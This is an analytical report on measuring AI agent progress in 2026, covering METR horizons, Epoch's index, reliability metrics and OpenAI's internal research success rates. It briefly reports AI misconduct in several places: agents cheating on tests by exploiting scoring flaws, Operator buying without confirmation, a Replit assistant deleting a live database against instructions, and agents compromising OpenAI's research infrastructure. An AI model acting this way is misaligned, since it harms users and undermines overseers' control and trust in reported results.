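In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considered higher figures unreliable with the tasks it was using. Timothy B. Lee had warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), that the chart might soon be obsolete.

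OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem in June. An agent can cheat on a test, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, and testers must decide how to count such attempts. Depending on that decision, Sol's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, which equals four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

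By the lower figure, Sol was no better than Opus 4.6 had been in February, so agents would appear to have stalled during Zuckerberg's four months, whereas by the higher figure they had improved more than twentyfold. METR also skips some releases and measures others late, according to its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A four-month window may therefore contain very few models. We can't determine from the METR series whether progress in agents sped up that spring.

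### Epoch's evidence that progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration over a longer period and on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% horizons, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The paper fits eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a straight line, the slowest-growing, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting, so a straight line on that measure means steady exponential growth.

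A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers scored the curves on prediction. They fitted each curve to the early models only, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the procedure until they had used all the data.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up relative to a single straight-line trend from 2023. Two lines fit the scores best, one for ordinary models and another for the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, after which their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast.

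If that description is right, progress sped up once and then continued at the new rate. Agents in the spring of 2026 would have been improving far faster than in 2023 but no faster than in 2025, and an executive who expected a further speed-up would have been wrong. But several continuously accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, and its results do not show whether the acceleration ended.

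WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of a speed-up. Models taking the test get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not trained for those conditions. The lack of a speed-up may also be a statistical accident, because the data include only about a year of results from before the reasoning models.

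The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, partly because reinforcement learning needs a quick way to tell success from failure. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work without such a check.

### Zuckerberg's four months on Epoch's index

Scores on Epoch's index rose across three public models released between early March and Zuckerberg's town hall on 2 July. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 157.9, and its GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scored 161.3. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and it scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro in a later edition of Epoch's table.

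The first step is 3.4 points and the second 0.8, which makes 4.2 points in 96 days:

4.2 ÷ 96 × 365 ≈ 16 points a year

Epoch puts the recent trend at 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate the index would have risen by 3.7 to 3.9 points over the same 96 days. It actually rose by a quarter to half a point more than that.

A rise of 4.2 points in 96 days is too little to tell steady growth from slightly faster growth. An acceleration from 15 points a year to 18 would have added only 0.8 points in that time. Epoch's re-estimates alone can account for a difference that small. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a score of 142.3 in one edition of the table and 142.7 in another. If measurement error had made the 4.2-point rise two points too large or too small, the true rate would have been about 8 points a year or about 24. Over three years, the same error would change the annual rate by only 0.7 points.

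The choice of dates matters even more, because the top score rises in steps when companies release models.

| Start | End | Rise | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March, GPT-5.4 Pro | 9 June, Fable 5 | 4.2 | 96 | 16 |
| 5 March, GPT-5.4 Pro | 23 April, GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.4 | 49 | 25 |
| 23 April, GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 June, Fable 5 | 0.8 | 47 | 6 |
| 5 March, GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 July, if Fable 5 still led | 4.2 | 119 | 13 |

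Progress would appear to slow sharply if measured from 23 April, but to surge if measured up to that date. Starting on 2 March, exactly four months before the town hall, would also change the result, because GPT-5.4 Pro wasn't out yet. The starting score would come from an older model, so any gain from GPT-5.4 Pro would count towards the rise.

Still, the index can test larger claims. If progress had halted, the index would not have risen. If progress had doubled in speed, to about 30 points a year, the index would have risen by nearly eight points, almost twice what it did. Public models most likely kept improving at about the rate of the previous two years. This agrees with Zuckerberg's remark that development had not "really accelerated", but does not support the interpretation that agents had stopped getting better.

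The index is a limited measure of progress in agents. It combines many benchmarks, and not all of them test agents, so progress in agents could have sped up or slowed down while the overall score rose steadily. It also provides little information about models that companies have not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue from public models alone that the rate of progress has not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos, but he thinks internal models rule this out.

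### Objections to the METR graph

Nathan Witkin rejects the METR series altogether. In *Against the METR graph*, he argues that it tells us "almost nothing" about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human completion times come from a small, biased sample.

He acknowledges that much of his case about the tasks comes from Kwa and colleagues. The tasks lack much of what an engineer deals with in an ordinary week. A program has to be able to score every task, which excludes much of the work that calls for judgement. Agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they seldom have to ration a scarce resource, and few of their mistakes have serious consequences.

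To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation is novel or changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but performance improved at a similar pace on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. So the lack of realism may inflate estimates of how long a task agents can handle without distorting estimates of how fast they are improving.

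This reply is decent but incomplete. Their experiments could detect only large differences in trend, and even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison does not cover the work that Witkin thinks the graph leaves out.

They also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and found exponential growth with an even shorter doubling time. That result now looks less reliable, because OpenAI audited the set in February 2026 and found faulty tests and evidence that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

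The choice of human testers could bias METR's estimates in either direction. Most of the professionals had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they were faster than typical engineers, the tasks would look shorter than they are and METR would understate the horizons. Unfamiliarity with the project would slow testers down and lead METR to overstate the horizons. Outside testers took roughly ten times as long as METR's own engineers, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon based on the testers' times might have a horizon of only an hour based on the engineers' times.

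A bias that affects all tasks equally does not change the doubling time, since it multiplies every horizon by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues similarly say that their forecast of agents doing days or weeks of work within a decade would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten. An error of that size would shift the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at seven months each.

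A bias that grows with task length is more serious. If METR's estimates were right for short tasks but twice the true human time for the longest ones, the newest agents' horizons could be up to twice as long as they should be, and the chart could show a doubling that never happened. Witkin's objection is strong here, because METR had estimated the human times for most of the long tasks in the January edition without timing anyone.

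Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the authors has answered critics of the method and maintains that the central findings still hold.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded to the alarm over the Mythos result in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objected to the 50% threshold, writing that METR might be running out of tasks that Mythos fails half the time but would have plenty of room left if it required 80% or 95% success. He also pointed out that the graph covers only software development, and that Mythos was not far off the trend on Epoch's broader index.

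He is right that 50% is a poor success rate for most paid work. This is less of a problem for measuring the pace of progress because, as he concedes, the curve for 80% success has much the same shape. The success rate needed also depends on the task. Lewis observes that any success rate at all would be transformative for a task like making scientific breakthroughs.

Marcus attributes much of the recent advance to added tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than to larger models. Gains from these tools still count as progress in agents, since the tools are part of the agent. But the source of the gains matters for forecasts, because improvements from better tools may not continue just because companies spend more on training.

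Ramez Naam, a technology writer, goes furthest in arguing that the benchmarks are unrealistic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark horizons with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work and finds that the horizons in real work are far shorter.

### Tests of open-ended work

METR's researchers share part of this concern, and their November update includes tasks that need judgement. In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers grade the designs. In another, models score philosophical arguments. They did this worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

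The same summary gives two verdicts on AI-designed evaluations that are hard to reconcile. METR's staff did not consider any of them useful, yet METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. The bar may be lower than usefulness, so that a design can be competent without being worth running, or the first verdict may cover designs from before the newest models. In either case, reporting only that no AI-designed evaluation was useful leaves out a real improvement.

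The grades show that models improved over the year, but they only rank the designs, so they cannot show whether the improvement sped up. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR had used a similar mix of tasks in September to examine Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). It had ten business days of access and ran five tasks, including one built on a set of rated conceptual arguments. METR called the work preliminary. Anthropic did not pay for it but could review and edit the summary.

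Agents can also struggle with open-ended work that a computer scores automatically. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed target in the least time, and they have to think of a new improvement to beat the record. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps.

METR used the speedrun to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It interviewed two of the most active volunteers and estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Most of those hours went on ideas that failed. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each per run and had them start from a version that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from 2025, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 achieved a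 gain of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000, but calls this estimate very uncertain.

From these results METR calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person deliver the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the better buy. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so agents were beginning to be worth their cost on small budgets, unlike the models of 2025. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the speedrun, but found many of them unoriginal.

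The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work, using freelance projects that clients once paid people to do in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' results. At the index's launch in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. The figure predates every 2026 model, so it doesn't show what agents can do now.

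The 2026 evidence on research itself is suggestive but limited. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and people may be harsh judges of others' work on their own questions. But a test that checked only whether the agents' code ran would have missed the judges' objections.

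## Tests of whether agents succeed every time

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate can be a useful assistant, but that people should not leave it to work unsupervised if they cannot predict which tasks it will fail. They think coding assistants spread so widely despite their mistakes because people review their work.

If agents had become more capable without becoming more reliable, a company like Meta could have gained little from using them even as their test results improved.

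### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through n steps without an error is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% removes nine in ten errors and extends that to 693 steps. If errors compound in this way, a growing time horizon is a sign that agents are making fewer mistakes per step.

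Real steps aren't independent, mainly because agents can notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A later version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons primarily to agents being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

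Some mistakes that agents make can't be repaired. Rabanser and colleagues cite OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and an assistant from the software company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats recoverability as a separate part of reliability for agents that act on outside systems.

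An agent may also repeat the same error on every attempt, in which case retrying doesn't help. For example, it may misread a customer's request the same way each time and book the wrong flight, even if it carries out every later step correctly. Testers have to repeat a task to find out whether a failure was bad luck or a consistent weakness.

### Repeating the same task

The usual measure for repeated trials is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer. When an agent attempts each task n times, the paper treats its average success rate (pass^1) as capability and the share of tasks it solves every time (pass^n) as reliability.

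METR broke down results by task for an agent built on GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, two-thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved. If it had instead had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2% of them.

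A pass^k score depends on what counts as success. For example, an agent might pay the correct refund but also cancel the customer's return flight. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* proposes counting a run only if it leaves the system's stored records correct and has no side effects. Pass^k also mixes reliability with capability, since an agent that fails every task scores zero even though it is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate the two.

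### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that this definition doesn't yet work for agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so even "failure" is ambiguous, and nobody can list in advance the web pages and requests an agent will encounter. The researchers therefore devised 12 metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, for four dimensions of reliability that recur in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

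| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each kind of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's actions into another's, relative to the longer run |
| | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for costs, time and similar quantities |
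| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate and capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
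| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where success is 1 and failure 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, which count as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 |

Outcome consistency gives an agent a score of 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. If one run differs from the other four, the score falls to 0.36, and a three–two split lowers it to 0.04. The scale doesn't quite reach zero in practice, because an agent whose every run was a coin toss would still average 0.2 by chance. The formula corrects an error that readers found in an earlier preprint.

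An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating between good and bad results. If an agent reports 70% confidence in everything it does and is right 70% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check because it is the same for all of them. The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score as the measure of predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

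They applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted two benchmarks:

- τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a user and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.
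- GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, ranging from simple lookups to problems that require several tools. The agent has to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps.

The agents attempted every task five times under the same conditions. They also attempted each task with five rewordings of the instructions, with changed data formats, and with tools that had a 20% chance of failing. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence in the result.

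### What the study found

Reliability improved slightly and unevenly over 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially. Calibration got noticeably better, especially in Anthropic's models. On τ-bench, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

Outcome consistency stayed low and did not reliably improve across both benchmarks. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a problem.

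Most models coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. The newest models handled rewording modestly better.

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Discrimination, the ability of models to tell their successes from their failures, also improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones.

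One likely reason is that τ-bench gives the agent a fixed set of tools, one database and a written policy, so there are few ways to go wrong and a developer can train for most of them. GAIA tasks are more open, and an agent may start each run with a different search, reach different pages and give a different answer. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this difference in structure only as a possible explanation, and note that the difficulty of the benchmarks or the test procedure may also contribute. If this explanation is right, agents should become more consistent at jobs like handling refunds before they do at jobs like research on the open web.

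Some features of the study may hide real progress. The scores for handling failed tools and changed formats make up two-ninths of the overall score, and most models are already near the maximum on both, so that part has little room to rise. The researchers also turned off a setting that adds randomness to a model's output, except in reasoning models, which don't let users change it. Reasoning models became common only in late 2024, so newer models may have run with more randomness than older ones, which would make them look less consistent.

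Other features work in the opposite direction. An agent that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence has a Brier-based score of 0.75, while one that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence scores 0.91. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy. Rising accuracy should therefore have raised the overall score, which makes the small rise more striking.

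The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks. An agent's outcome consistency rises by about 0.025 if it succeeds in all five attempts at a single task rather than four of them. The researchers used one harness for each benchmark and plan to test products such as Claude Code, which may behave differently.

The overall finding is sound for these two benchmarks, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown. A slowdown would mean that reliability had improved faster at some earlier time, and the study found slow improvement over the whole period.

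### Horizons at 80% success

METR's 80% horizons are another way to ask for more than occasional success. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple rule for relating them to the 50% horizons. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element:

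P = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Setting the success rate P to 80% gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. The formula is the compounding-error model with task length measured in minutes instead of steps.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks. Ord's rule predicts from this an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. For a 27-minute task, the rule predicts a failure rate of about 6%, while METR's fitted curve gives 20%. Applied to the agent's results on short tasks, the rule would underestimate how well it did on long ones.

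*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reproduces METR's statement that Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest 50% horizon METR had published, but an 80% horizon below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. Someone who followed only the 80% figures would have concluded in December 2025 that agents had stalled.

Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

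P = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

This is Ord's original rule when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the risk of failure is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which would be 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. Using this lower k accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall.

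The risk of failure may fall during a run because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty for the agent, not because the agent becomes more careful. Runs on tasks it can't do fail early, so the runs that continue are mostly on tasks it handles well. METR's breakdown for GPT-5 fits this explanation. The 80% horizon therefore only partly measures whether an agent can repeat its successes, because an agent can miss the threshold by always failing one task in five.

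### How much of the shortfall is real

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from METR's statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the standard S-shaped curve assumes almost certain success on very short tasks. Agents occasionally fail these tasks, and fitting those failures flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

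To measure this effect, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the agent succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

Across recent models, other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizon by up to 100% and lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%. If both limits applied to Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would rise from 27 to 54 minutes, and Ord's original rule would then predict about 60. Although that is an extreme case, the shortfall could be much smaller than the published figures suggest. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake that had generally lowered 80% horizons, and the 27-minute figure predates that correction.

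METR then tested which curves best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The best one gave every model the same slope. On that curve, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the apparent differences in that fraction may be mostly noise. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. He suspects there is too little data on any one model.

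These problems make it hard to say whether later models narrowed the gap.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | Reported 80% horizon | Reported as share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Time Horizon 1.1 | about 12 h | about 3.9 h | a little over 1 h | somewhat over a quarter |
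| Claude Mythos Preview, Time Horizon 1.1 | at least 16 h | at least 5.2 h | about 4 h | at most 78% |

Opus 4.6 did not narrow the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Mythos may have, if Naam is right to read its 80% horizon as four hours on METR's chart, but the figure for its 50% horizon is only a lower limit. If that horizon were about 43 hours, the ratio between the two would be the same as for Opus 4.5.

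The rise in the 80% horizon itself is clearer. Between 20 February 2026, when METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart, and 8 May, when it added Mythos, the best 80% horizon grew from a little over one hour to about four. METR has more tasks of that length than of 16 hours or longer, so it can measure the 80% horizon of a model whose 50% horizon is too long to measure. Two models are too few to establish a growth rate, but Naam also reports that an 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on Epoch's index, which implies a doubling roughly every four months at the index's pace of 14 to 15 points a year. METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar.

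### What a 99% horizon would require

METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it hasn't measured them. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Marcus objects that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether the curves will keep rising at those success rates.

His objection has some force. If an agent fails 2% of even the easiest tasks because of random slips, it has no 99% horizon, however long its 50% horizon becomes. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is also a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's, and the data don't show which curve is right. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and thinks much useful work requires that level of success.

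### Whether reliability is where progress slowed

In the Princeton study, consistency between runs has been nearly flat, while calibration and rule-following have improved. METR's 80% horizons have grown about as fast as its 50% horizons. Neither set of results shows reliability falling in general. The Princeton study provides good evidence that reliability has risen more slowly than capability, but METR's horizons do not.

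The two results are compatible because they measure different things. An agent can raise its 80% horizon by mastering tasks it used to fail every time, but this doesn't improve its outcome consistency, because consistent failure already scored 1. Failures on a given task also fall rather slowly, even when horizons grow very fast. For example, suppose an agent's success rate on a 27-minute task follows the curve METR fitted to Opus 4.5, and the 50% horizon doubles every four months while the slope stays the same.

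| Time from start | 50% horizon | Failure rate on a 27-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.8 hours | 20% |
| 1 year | 39 hours | 7% |
| 2 years | 308 hours | 2% |

The horizon grows eightfold in the first year, while the failure rate falls by about two-thirds. Reaching 99% success would take nearly eight doublings, or about two years and eight months. Progress does not slow in this example, but a business that needs 99% success would have to supervise the agent throughout that time, even as test results kept breaking records. A manager who used each gain to assign longer tasks would see no fall in the failure rate.

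An executive might easily take this for a slowdown. That might be one reason Zuckerberg was disappointed while horizons were growing quickly, though he didn't mention reliability in the remarks Reuters reported.

The evidence is too coarse to test his four months directly. Only a few of the 15 models in the Princeton study date from spring 2026, and none from later that year. The study therefore can't show whether newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are more consistent, or whether the acceleration Amodei described in September extended to reliability.

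## Success rates on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Work inside a company is less clearly defined than a benchmark task. Goals can change partway through, as Lee observes, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. OpenAI has published success rates for agents doing this kind of work for its own researchers. The records cover January to October 2026, including both the spring that disappointed Zuckerberg and the summer when Amodei saw AI advancing "drastically faster".

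### How OpenAI scores its agents

The first figures appeared on 6 September in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). They cover tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents in the course of their work. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. It uses an AI system, which it calls an "agentic classifier", to judge whether the agent succeeded. It groups the tasks by difficulty, using an estimate of how long a person would need for each, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks.

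The September chart leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate considerably. If the classifier labeled 46 tasks as successes, 54 as failures and 30 as uncertain, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 58%.

OpenAI also records whether a person had to intervene. Among the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the six months before the September post, more than half involved at least one intervention. A task can therefore count as a success even if a person corrected the agent along the way. This helps explain why OpenAI could say in the same post that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition includes human direction and covers what the system can do, not how often it succeeds without help.

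### The November results

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It reports how often agents completed tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October | Fall in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 30% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 25% |

Success doubled in the shorter band and rose to 2.7 times its March level in the longer one. The last column, calculated from the other two, makes the same change look smaller. In October, agents working on their own still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and a researcher who mainly noticed failures would have seen them fall by less than a third.

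Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
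|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Code ranks near the bottom, even though agents do best on programming benchmarks. A benchmark problem usually comes with everything needed to solve it, while serving code has to fit into a large system that other people keep changing. Monitoring may be easier than its length suggests, since a person who spends four hours watching a training run may be waiting for most of that time.

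### Whether the tasks changed

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The effect could be large. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving-code tasks, and agents succeed at 79% of the former and 25% of the latter throughout the year. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, overall success rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved.

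Changes in the tasks given to agents may have affected their success rates. In the September post, OpenAI classified the text its agents produced by type of work. The amount of text grew in every category between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of task at which agents succeed most often. However, researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Comparing tasks of the same length only partly corrects for this, because a two-hour task in October may still have been harder than a two-hour task in March. The published figures don't show which change mattered more.

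A shutdown and new restrictions also disrupted OpenAI's research over the summer. On 20 July the company shut down its training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with significant restrictions, and on 7 August it further restricted Astra, its most capable model. In the following week, computing power for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by another 59%, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models. If new restrictions blocked some of the agents' tools, the October results could understate what the agents would have achieved under the old rules.

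### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The top tenth of researchers by usage reached at least $23,000 a day. By mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, iXBT reports. Someone with 16 agents can discard several failed attempts and still benefit if the failures are easy to spot. But they are often hard to spot, since work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct, according to TechRadar.

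OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae describes another poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

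These choices are hypothetical, and the researchers making them build the product and don't pay to use it. Their answers are still evidence that agents can be very valuable to a team without completing most long tasks alone. They are also a reason not to treat the unaided success rate as a measure of how much agents speed up research.

OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep up with these measures. As agents take over some tasks, the remaining ones become the bottleneck, and experiments still need computing power. The company's index of model capability, built partly from internal tests, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 on Epoch AI's index, which uses a different mix of tests. That is at most a modest acceleration, in a period when agents' success on long research tasks doubled.

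### Google's chart and Naam's case against the benchmarks

Naam bases his case against the benchmarks on these company records. In September, he used OpenAI's data from January to July in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, which reports that agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and that their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. The results for July alone were similar.

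For comparison, Naam estimated the benchmark horizons of OpenAI's newest models from their scores on Epoch's index, assuming that horizons double with every five points. This gave 80% horizons of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast in which AI systems soon take over AI research, also implied about 11 hours by July 2026. He conceded that the comparison wasn't "apples-to-apples", but thought the difference too large to dismiss.

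Google DeepMind then published a similar chart when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam derived 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI from this chart and OpenAI's November update. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and errors in the agents' tools.

| Record | 80% horizon at work | Benchmark-based estimate | Ratio |
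|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January to July | about 15 minutes | about 4 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 16 |
| OpenAI, November update, adjusted | 16 minutes | about 9 hours | 33 |
| Google, one period | 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |

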